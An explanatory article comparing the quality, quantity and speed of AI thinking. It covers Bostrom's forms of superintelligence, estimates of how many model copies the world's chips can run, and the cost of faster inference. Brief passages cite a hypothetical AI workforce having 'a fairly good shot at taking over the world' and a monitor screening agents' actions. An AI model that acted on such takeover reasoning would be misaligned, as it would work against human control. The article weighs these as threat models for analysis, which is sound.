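# Quality, quantity and speed of AI cognition and what each contributes to strategic capability

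## What do quality, quantity and speed of AI thinking mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can outperform people by solving problems they cannot solve, by running as many copies at once, or by thinking faster. Writers on AI often call all three advantages "intelligence". The distinction matters when estimating how much power a system would give whoever controls it, because the three cost different amounts, help with different work and only partly substitute for one another. *Quality* is how hard a problem one copy of the system can solve given enough time. *Quantity* is how many copies run at the same time. *Speed* is how much thinking one copy does per unit of clock time.

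An engineer needs a month, about 160 working hours, to find out why a new battery fails. She spends sixty of those hours making and checking guesses, and she has to check each guess before she knows what to guess next. She spends the other hundred reading test logs, which she can do in any order. If she thought and read ten times faster, she would finish in 16 hours, or two working days. If a thousand equally good engineers joined her instead, they would get through the logs in about six minutes, but the guessing and checking would still take sixty hours. The job would last a week and a half, plus the time it takes to brief a thousand people.

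A single, more able engineer working at ordinary speed may recognise the fault from a handful of logs and skip most of the work. She may also find a cause that neither the fast engineer nor the crowd would have found in a year. But if confirming a guess requires charging and draining a cell two hundred times, all of them have to wait for the test to finish.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

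The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the distinction in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term "superintelligence" for an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He distinguishes three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together perform at a level that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

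Bostrom's example of speed is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, on fast hardware. In the passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, an emulation at ten thousand times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. To the slower of these two minds a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. (For a fall of one metre the arithmetic gives about an hour and a quarter, but the picture is right.)

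The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, objected that speed cannot be enough for superintelligence, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. This is true of calculators, but Bostrom's definition already requires the ability to do everything a human intellect can do. Another of Wilks's objections is stronger. Someone with a superfast mind would still turn the pages of a phone directory with ordinary hands, and Wilks suspects Bostrom of confusing a fast mind with a fast body. Bostrom's teacup passage encourages this confusion. Its observer has time to order a replacement cup, but the shop would still deliver it at the usual pace.

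The collective form is less clear-cut. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, compares intelligence to baking, since a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. On this view, "collective" describes a means of getting faster or better results, and it has drawbacks. The task has to break into parts, the parts have to communicate, and a group produces a single item more slowly than one comparably fast individual. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide concludes that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well. It mostly dismisses one possible exception, the variety of knowledge in a group, because a single fast system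 could try varied approaches one after another.

Bostrom measures a fast mind against a human being, but a collective against the best existing cognitive systems, including companies and scientific fields. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* found this strange, and it does make the forms hard to compare. Bostrom also lets a collective improve through better organisation as well as more members. A plain count of copies is a narrower measure of quantity and easier to work with.

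Bostrom explains quality superintelligence mostly by analogy to the gap between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, though it might be no faster at the work they can do. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes keeping an AI at or below human level by restricting its memory, clock speed or electricity, but concedes that an AI whose hardware limits it to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

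Each form suits different tasks, and Bostrom calls what a form can do by itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after building the other forms. He holds that all three have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology for the rest. Wilks questions why a faster intelligence should produce a leap in quality if speed and quality are independent. He points out that AI improved because of better theories and algorithms, together with larger capacity, and not because of faster processors alone. But Bostrom's claim is about what a fast mind would do with its time. If human researchers can eventually design a better mind, an emulation doing their work ten thousand times faster can presumably design it sooner. This argument depends on two premises, that human-level research can eventually design a better mind and that waiting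 for experiments would not hold the emulation up. It also leaves open how long it would take one form to develop the others, which matters a good deal when rivals are competing.

### Tokens, copies and the order of work

Engineers can measure, or at least test, all three dimensions in the language models behind current AI systems. A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. A *copy* is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a trained model. A copy's speed is roughly the number of tokens it processes per second, and quantity is the number of copies that the available inference compute can run at once.

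*Serial* steps must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. Different workers can do *parallel* steps at the same time. The engineer's chain of guesses was serial, and her log reading was parallel. A language model's own reasoning is largely serial, since it normally writes each token based on all the earlier ones. A second copy of the model can explore another line of thought, but it can't write the end of the first copy's argument before the middle exists.

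### One function for all three

The three dimensions fit into a single expression. Let $P$ be the chance that a system succeeds at a task $x$ within clock time $t$ when $n$ copies work on it:

$$P(x, t, n) = F_q\big(x,\; v\,(t-w),\; n\big)$$

Here $v$ is the speed of one copy in tokens per hour, and $w$ is the fraction of time the system spends waiting for a laboratory, a person or slow software. The bracketed product is therefore how much thinking each copy does. The subscript $q$ stands for quality. Two systems of different quality have different functions $F$, even with the same speed and number of copies.

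Doubling $v$ has the same effect on $P$ as doubling the thinking time, so a slower copy can match a faster one's success rate by working longer. The writer Vernor Vinge made this point with his remark about a dog's mind running at very high speed. Speed determines whether an answer arrives in time to be useful. Sandberg (2018) gives the example of treating a medical condition before it turns serious. Increasing $v$ does not shorten $w$, so if a project consists of one week of thought and three weeks of waiting, even infinite speed saves only one week.

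Raising $n$ adds copies, which can divide up the parallel parts of a task or try separate approaches to the whole task. How much the extra copies help depends on the task and on whether anyone can recognise the right answer among many wrong ones.

Suppose two AI systems work on the same set of hard problems, each with ample time and copies. System A's success rate levels off at 95%, and system B's at 30%. More speed or copies would not help B, so the remaining gap of 65 points is a difference in quality. This is the most usable definition of quality, but it requires a finite budget, such as a thousand copies for a year. With unlimited time and a perfect checker, even a program that types random characters would eventually produce any proof, and every such gap would close. The measured gap therefore depends somewhat on the budget chosen. It also varies by task, so a system can have high quality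 in mathematics and low quality in negotiation.

The dimensions together determine inference compute, which is the total number of tokens, $n \times v \times (t-w)$, multiplied by the computation per token. Ten million tokens could come from one copy working for a hundred hours or a hundred copies working for one hour. The computation is about the same, but the single copy can follow a chain of reasoning a hundred times longer.

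### A "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a figure or benchmark for each dimension. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a "powerful AI", which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats that definition word for word, then asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when such a country appears, around 2027.

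| Dimension | Amodei, 2024 | Amodei, 2026 thought experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist |
| Quantity | Millions of copies, on the computers that trained the model | 50 million |
| Speed | Roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Hundreds of times human speed; ten cognitive actions to each human one |

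The speed figure is the best supported, because it described systems that already existed in 2024. Amodei noted that a model read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in perhaps twenty. At 500 words per page, that is about 33 written tokens per second. He also said that larger models tend to be slower and better chips faster, and that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. The quantity figure was a projection from the expected size of computing clusters by about 2027. He assumed the quality figure in order to ask what would follow from such a system.

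The 2026 numbers are less precise. Amodei introduces the 50 million with the word "say", and he does not explain why AI that runs hundreds of times faster than people would take only ten actions for each of theirs. Waiting for people and machines might explain the difference. Retellings also change what the figures mean. Fortune (2026) turned the headcount into a measure of quality by describing a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Copies of one model start with the same training, so 50 million of them initially know roughly what one does.

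Amodei does not expect such a country to transform the world in days. He proposes that people ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists ask about the returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Similarly, cells grow at their own pace, and particle physicists with too little data might not do drastically better even if they were superintelligent. But his phrase combines quality, quantity and speed, whose returns can differ. He argues that some discoveries in biology had to wait for earlier ones, while many, perhaps most, were independent of each other. If he is right, more copies of an AI would help biology a great deal, because laboratories could pursue the independent discoveries at the same time. In a field where each result depends on the last, most of those copies would have nothing to work on.

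### Strategic capability, and why one score is not enough

*Strategic capability* is the ability to reach one's goals against opponents who adapt, whether by research, persuasion, cyber operations, economic strength or force. It differs from test performance because opponents change what they do when one starts to succeed. Amodei writes that his hypothetical "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could divide its efforts among software design, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft, and he thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a single actor could prevail over all others combined.

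Critics have disputed the inference from intelligence to power. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom makes world domination depend on relative intelligence but never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and humans to a man and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if they are more like an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but not correspondingly more power over the world. Separating quality, quantity and speed makes Davis's question easier to test, though it doesn't answer it, because one can ask whether better thinking, more thinkers or faster thinking would have changed the result of a particular contest.

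A single number can't show quality, quantity and speed separately. Forecasters sometimes count *human-equivalent workers*, where one worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. A million of them might be a million copies at human speed or ten thousand copies at a hundred times human speed. The two groups are about equally good at sorting a large archive. They are very different for a defender with ten minutes to understand an attack on a network, because each fast copy gets the equivalent of nearly seventeen hours of consecutive thought, while each slow copy gets ten minutes. The count also leaves out whether any copy in either group could find a flaw that skilled people miss.

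A *time horizon* comes closer to measuring quality. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. It also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during the test. Because its unit is human hours, a time horizon doesn't measure speed or quantity. An AI with an eight-hour horizon might need ten minutes or two days for an eight-hour task, and its owner might be able to afford to run five copies or five million.

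## How many copies of an AI can run at once?

To find the number of copies, divide the available inference compute by the compute that one copy uses. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. A language model performs about two of them per token for each *active parameter*, meaning each of the learned numbers that take part in producing that token. Suppose an owner's chips deliver $C$ useful FLOP per second, the model has $a$ active parameters, and each copy runs at $v$ tokens per second. Then the number of copies is

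$$n = \frac{C}{2\,a\,v}$$

A copy of a model with 100 billion active parameters, running at 50 tokens per second, needs $10^{13}$ FLOP per second. Chips that deliver $10^{19}$ FLOP per second could run a million such copies. In this simple estimate, doubling the speed of every copy halves the number that can run at once.

Many copies of an AI can share the same chips. A large model's parameters are spread across many chips, which usually work on hundreds of tasks at once. Each time the chips fetch the parameters from memory, they use them to write the next token of every task. Each task counts as a copy here. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while one running installation of it needs only a few dozen. This suggests that the training chips could run about a thousand installations, and potentially hundreds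 of thousands of copies.

### Why training hardware can run so many copies

Training a large model on an enormous amount of text within months takes a huge number of chips working in parallel. Once training ends, the same chips can run the model. Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) calculates how many tokens they could produce.

Let the model have $p$ parameters, and let running it for one token cost $kp$ FLOP, where $k$ is a constant. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws, an empirical rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, recommend training on a number of tokens proportional to the parameters. Call that number $mp$, with $m$ about 20. Learning from a token costs about three times as much as merely running the model on it, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to adjust the parameters. Training therefore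 costs $3kmp^2$ in total. If it takes $N$ seconds, the cluster can afterwards produce

$$\frac{3kmp^2/N}{kp} = \frac{3mp}{N} \text{ tokens per second}$$

A cluster that could train a model with 100 trillion parameters in a year could then use it to produce about 200 million tokens per second. A model with ten times as many parameters would need ten times as much compute per token, but a hundred times as much for training. Training it in a year would therefore take a cluster a hundred times larger, which could produce 2 billion tokens per second. Under these assumptions, the cluster needed to train a larger model could also run more copies of it.

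Finnveden also estimated a rough lower bound on the number of copies that could run worldwide. He assumed a developer trained a model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips then in existence. The model would have about 11 trillion parameters, and those chips could generate 23 million tokens per second with it, enough for around 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. After a smaller training run, the training cluster could run fewer copies, but most of the world's chips would be free to run more. He thought a quarter was probably too high, since many chips lack the memory for a model of that size.

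Developers choose the value of $m$. They can train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so that each copy takes less compute to run. For a fixed training budget, halving the parameters doubles the training tokens, and the cluster can run twice as many copies.

Holden Karnofsky estimated a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that it takes $10^{30}$ FLOP to train and $10^{14}$ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could therefore run the AI for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, which he compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age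 population. The number that can run at once depends on how long training took, because faster training requires a larger cluster. A cluster that finished training in 100 days could run more than a billion copies at a time.

Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies is higher than Finnveden's 500,000 mainly because of two assumptions. Karnofsky's cluster is about thirty times as powerful, if both clusters spend a year on training, and each of his copies needs about a twentieth as much compute. Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies falls between the two.

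An owner with more chips can also use them to train a better model. Epoch AI treats output as a function $f(T, I)$ of training compute $T$ and inference compute $I$. It assumes that doubling $I$ doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. It also assumes that a developer can cut training compute by a factor $x$ and make up for it by multiplying inference compute by $x^c$. Together these imply

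$$f(T, I) \propto I \cdot T^{c}$$

Epoch's earlier research suggests that $c$ is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples the output. One doubling comes from additional copies and the other from a model that gets more done with the same compute. A human workforce doesn't get this benefit because one person's education can't be copied into another. One kind of compute can be traded for the other only over a few orders of magnitude, and any product needs some minimum amount of computation. The calculation also assumes that twice as many copies do twice the work, which is true only if the work can be divided among them.

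Companies keep training new models while they run their current ones. In 2025 Epoch estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute to run models. If the company had stopped all training and experiments, it could have run a little over twice as many copies.

### How many workers did OpenAI have in 2025?

Tokens per second don't measure how much work gets done. In 2025, when OpenAI was serving GPT-5, Epoch AI tried to convert OpenAI's output into an equivalent number of human workers. It called the result a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

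Epoch estimated the daily number of tokens in two ways. The first used hardware. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day after allowing for idle capacity. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT traffic. Epoch assumed about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for software that calls the model directly, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion.

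It is harder to decide how many tokens make up a human working day. People think far more than they write, so Epoch started from an estimated thinking speed of 380 words per minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch's alternative method compares AI and people by the work they finish. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a set of mostly software tasks with known completion times for skilled people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of work would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

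Other researchers have divided the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's computation. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, OpenAI's chips would match only about 100,000 brains.

All three start with the same hardware. What differs is how much computation they assign to one person's day, which the third column works out from Epoch's figures:

| Yardstick | One person's day | Implied FLOP per person per day | Workers |
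|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | about $10^{17}$ | 80 million |
| METR tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | $4 \times 10^{17}$ to $4 \times 10^{18}$ | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain computation | $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, all day | about $9 \times 10^{19}$ | about 100,000 |

By these figures, a brain performs over two hundred times as much computation per token of thought as GPT-5 does. This could be because human thoughts contain much more than the words in them, or because brains spend most of their computation on things like sight and movement. The brain figure could also be wrong. Karnofsky used a figure one-tenth as large, and Epoch says the brain's computation is hard to determine. The brain-based estimate also counts 24 hours of computation per worker each day, while the other two count eight. Using eight hours would triple the estimate to about 350,000, which is still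 far below the others.

The METR yardstick is the most useful for estimating a workforce, because it compares the work done and not the words or the computation behind it. Its weakness is that it covers a narrow range of work. Epoch points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thought, so a yardstick taken from software would undercount it as a translator. For this reason Epoch combined the thinking-speed and METR results instead of choosing one. Its median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. (Epoch describes the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the ratio to the 7 million median is about 70.)

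Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and about 700 times Epoch's rough count of employees at the leading AI companies. It is at most about a hundredth of the world's workforce.

These workers aren't the same as copies. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million per second, enough for about 4.4 million copies running around the clock at 50 tokens per second each. Each copy would write 4.3 million tokens a day, which at METR's rates is between 0.5 and 5 human working days of output.

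### World capacity in 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. It covers 3.4 million Blackwell chips installed or sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5 on Epoch's own index. Epoch used a timing model of the hardware, adjusted to fit real tests.

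The answer depends heavily on how much text each copy has to keep in view. The last column below divides Epoch's capacity by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed it considered acceptable to users:

| Text read for every 1,000 tokens written | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | about 170 million |
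| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million | about 14 million |

An *agent* here is a copy that uses tools, such as a code editor, to work through a task over many steps. It accumulates text as it works: the files it has opened, the errors it has encountered and its own earlier reasoning. The chips have to store a record of this text for each copy and read it to generate every new token. A fleet of chips that could hold 570 million short conversations can therefore run only 14 million long agent sessions. Most discussions of an AI workforce are about agents, so the lower rows are the relevant ones.

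At GPT-5's rates on METR's tasks, the middle row would equal roughly 65 to 650 million human-equivalent workers and the bottom row 5 to 54 million. The conversion is loose because Kimi K2.6 may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the same work. The estimates also assume that nearly half of all AI computing power runs one model. In practice, chips are divided among many companies, which also need them for training.

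Epoch expects this capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year for a model of fixed size, as companies install more and better chips. At that rate, the number of copies that can run at once doubles about every seven months. Growth would be faster if models became more efficient and slower if they became larger.

Demand seems to be growing faster. The number of tokens Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year, and so has the worldwide total estimated by the publication Exponential View, now about 5 billion per second. That total probably consists mostly of text that models read, which takes much less computation than text they write. Google processes 1.2 billion tokens per second, of which Epoch thinks only about 130 million may be written by models. There was therefore enough capacity for existing use in early 2026, at least when requests were short or of medium length.

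Software work could change that. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch converts to about a million written tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers reportedly had a daily allowance of $300, enough for 5 million written tokens from an expensive model or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it this heavily, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The top of that range is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply in long sessions.

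Epoch admits that its measures of demand are imperfect. They mix small models with large ones, prices changed over the period, and better efficiency both reduces the cost of existing uses and creates new ones. But if demand keeps growing three times as fast as capacity, large models will become more expensive to use, and the number of copies an organisation can run will depend on its budget or on whether it owns the chips. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at busy hours.

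Counts of running agents are rare. Anthropic published one in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds.

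If all 30,000 wrote 50 tokens per second without a break, they would produce 1.5 million tokens per second, or 0.3% of Epoch's lowest figure for world capacity, although Anthropic's models may take more compute to run than Kimi K2.6. The count shows how many copies Anthropic found worth running on one platform, with people still involved in all the work it measured. It doesn't show how many the company could run, because it leaves out Anthropic's customers and its other internal platforms. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that a monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. This screening also takes compute, and people have to handle the cases that a machine can't settle.

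### What long reasoning does to the count

Models now commonly write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes ten times as many tokens per task, the same number of copies finishes a tenth as many tasks in a given time, and so replaces a tenth as many human workers. Fewer copies can also run at once, because each one has to hold more text in memory.

The number of workers that AI could match depends heavily on how many tokens a day's work takes. Finnveden's lower bound of 23 million tokens per second, or 2 trillion a day, would equal 8 million workers if a working day took 240,000 tokens, the figure based on human thinking speed. At 8 million tokens, the top of the METR range, it would equal 250,000 workers. If a model needed 80 million tokens for a day's work, it would equal 25,000.

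Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies has the same problem, because he assumed that running the AI takes very little compute compared with training it. Suppose a developer reaches human level with a tenth of the training compute and makes up the difference with longer reasoning. If Epoch's $c$ is 1, each unit of work then takes ten times the inference compute. Because the training cluster is also a tenth of the size, it could do the work of about 3 million people instead of 300 million. The first human-level AI might arrive sooner this way but be scarce until its owner trained a more efficient version or rented more chips.

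Finnveden concluded that, with any model the world can afford to train, it will be able to generate far more tokens per second than it has AI researchers. When AI first contributes more to AI research than people do, the average token will therefore achieve less than a researcher does in a second of thought. The results will come from long chains of reasoning, dividing tasks into small parts, and generating many solutions and choosing among them. He admits that this assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people would do most of the research until AI systems became good enough to take it over.

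A commenter later objected that reasoning models had complicated this picture of "lots of mediocre thinking", since extra inference compute can sometimes improve what a model can do. Finnveden replied that he had already included systems that think for a long time. Both points seem right. But compute used for one long line of reasoning can't also run other copies, so an owner can't get a system's best performance and its largest number of copies from the same chips at the same time.

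### Only for tasks the AI can do

Epoch's 7 million workers could not have done the jobs of 7 million people, because GPT-5 failed many tasks no matter how much compute it used. If a model can't do a task with any number of tokens, running it on more chips doesn't provide any workers for that task.

The size of an AI workforce therefore depends on the kind of work. In 2025 OpenAI might have had the equivalent of tens of millions of translators and several million programmers for tasks of about an hour, but no copies that could run a large software project for a year. The size also depends on reliability. If a model succeeds on half of its attempts, its owner needs about two attempts per finished task, plus a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

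There is a strong incentive to use a model for tasks it can do. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100. But most jobs also include tasks the model can't do. If a model can write and test code but can't find out what a customer needs, a software company could run ten thousand copies and still take on no more projects than its staff have time to discuss with customers.

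## How fast can an AI think, and what does speed cost?

In 2026 the leading models write roughly 30 to 85 tokens per second for each user. Epoch AI estimates that humans think at about 8 tokens per second, which would make the models four to ten times as fast as a person. An owner who wants more speed has to run fewer copies. Under the formula $n = C/(2av)$, doubling the speed halves the number of copies, but the formula counts only arithmetic. Chips also have to fetch the model from memory, so reaching very high speeds means giving up many more copies than the formula implies.

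### Why a model writes one token at a time

To write a token, the computer passes the text so far through the layers of the model and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It can't start on the second new token before it has picked the first, because the first is part of the input for the second.

The whole prompt is there from the start, unlike the output, so the computer can process thousands of its tokens at once. It stores intermediate results for each token in a *cache* so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text for every token it writes.

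The slow part of writing is moving data. For every new token, the chips have to move the model's parameters, or *weights*, from nearby memory into the processors. Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch's estimate of world capacity, has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte each. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes (TB) per second, so one pass over all the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, which allows at most about 1,150 tokens per second.

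If the rack served only one user, its processors would be idle for most of that time, because writing one token takes very little arithmetic. The rack can instead use each read of the weights to write the next token for hundreds of users, which engineers call *batching*. It must still read each user's cache separately, since each cache holds a different text.

### What a smaller batch costs

Epoch AI worked through an idealised example in which $B$ users each send the rack a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 tokens back. Reading the weights takes 869 milliseconds in total, however many users there are, and reading the caches adds half a millisecond per user. The arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user, one for the prompt and half for the answer. The rack can fetch data and calculate at the same time, because the processors can start on the next batch's prompts while they wait for memory.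 The slower of the two jobs therefore determines how long a cycle takes:

$$t = \max(869 + 0.5B,\; 1.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The two are equal at $B = 869$. With fewer users, memory limits the pace, and with more users, arithmetic does.

Real hardware is slower. Epoch compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic and 30% of their rated memory speed. Each step also took an extra 5 milliseconds, for such things as communication between chips. With these corrections, the time per token in milliseconds is roughly $5 + \max(2.9 + 0.0017B,\; 0.0023B)$. The table applies both formulas, and speeds are in tokens per second:

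| Users ($B$) | Ideal speed per user | Ideal total | Corrected speed per user | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 | 124 | 12,000 |
| 869 | 767 | 667,000 | 107 | 93,000 |
| 1,738 | 384 | 667,000 | 93 | 161,000 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 | 36 | 356,000 |

In the ideal case, going from 1,738 users to 869 doubles everyone's speed and costs nothing in total output. Going from 869 to 100 makes each user only 42% faster and loses five sixths of the output, because the rack reads all the weights for so few people. (Kimi K2.6 uses only some of its weights for each token, so a rack with fewer than about a hundred users could skip part of the read and run somewhat faster than this.)

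The corrected figures allow less of a speedup. Cutting the batch from 10,000 users to 1,738 serves each user 2.6 times faster and reduces the rack's output by a little over half. Cutting it further, to 100, increases speed by only another third and loses over 90% of the remaining output. The 5-millisecond delay alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens per second, even if nobody else were using the rack.

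Speculative decoding gets around part of this limit. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens. Because the draft is already there, the large model can check all its tokens in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. Epoch estimates that this triples the rate of token generation for a batch of a given size. Total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because the method doesn't speed up reading the prompts. It also stops helping once arithmetic is the limit. With speculative decoding included, Epoch's full calculation gives about 400,000 tokens per second for the rack.

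The computer compares each token in a text with all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic for a prompt grows roughly with the square of its length. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, typical for a coding agent, the ideal rack reaches its maximum output at about 130 users instead of 869.

### 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) calculated both extremes of this trade-off for an AI company in 2027. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean assumed 1,000 chips of a type he expected the company to design itself. Each would have 17.8 TB of memory and read it at 720 TB per second, faster than Epoch's whole rack. The model would have 10 trillion parameters and take up 5 TB.

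To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip and fills 11 TB of the remaining memory with caches. Dean calculates that this is enough for 440 copies, each with 20,000 tokens of context. To write one token for every copy, the chip must read the model and all the caches, 16 TB in total, which it can do 45 times per second. To run copies as fast as possible, the company spreads each installation of the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on it. The ten chips then read only 5.3 TB to write one token for every copy, and together they read ten times as fast as one chip.

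| | Most copies | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Multiple of human thinking speed, at 8 tokens per second | about 6 | about 170 |

Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls about 15 times.

Most of that loss comes at the extreme. Dean guesses that in early 2027 the company would choose something in between, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips, for a total of 69 million tokens per second. The same chips running as many copies as possible would produce 79 million, so a fivefold gain in speed reduces output by only about 13%. At these batch sizes the chips still spend most of their time reading caches, and that work shrinks with the number of copies. With ten copies per installation,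 by contrast, 94% of the reading is weights.

The fast end of the forecast is less certain than the slow end. At 1,350 tokens per second, a copy has 0.74 milliseconds for each token, while Epoch found a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds on current hardware. Dean assumes that the links between the ten chips cause no delay, and thinks it unlikely that a fuller treatment would change the results much. But to reach that speed, the company would need either much faster links or very good speculative decoding. The slow end also has a problem, because an uncompressed cache of 20,000 tokens would take about 250 GB for a model of the dimensions Dean gives, and each of his 440 copies has only 25 GB. The forecast therefore seems to rely on compressing the caches about tenfold. This is plausible, since Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, but without compression the company could run only about 44,000 copies.

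An owner can also buy hardware built for speed. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer, with memory beside the processing units. By Dean's figures, it reads 21,000 TB per second, 36 times as fast as Epoch's rack, but holds only 44 GB. Storing Kimi K2.6 would take twelve chips, at $2 million to $3 million each. The 72 chips in an Nvidia rack would cost about $3.6 million in total at Dean's price for that generation.

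### What companies charge for speed

In Epoch's spot checks in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 generated 30 to 35 tokens per second, Claude Opus 4.7 generated 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 50 to 60. In *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*, the testing company Artificial Analysis later measured 71 tokens per second for OpenAI's September flagship.

AI companies now sell faster service separately. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with no change in its capabilities. When the company introduced the option in February, the programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude*, pointed out that it cost six times the normal price. By November the usual premium was a factor of two:

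| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $25 | $150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | $40 | $80 |

Sol's prices come from OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* and Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra's from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Fable's from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Customers who can wait pay less than the standard price. Fable 5.2 costs $20 per million output tokens when Anthropic can process the requests in bulk, so the same output costs $20, $40 or $80 depending on how soon the customer needs it.

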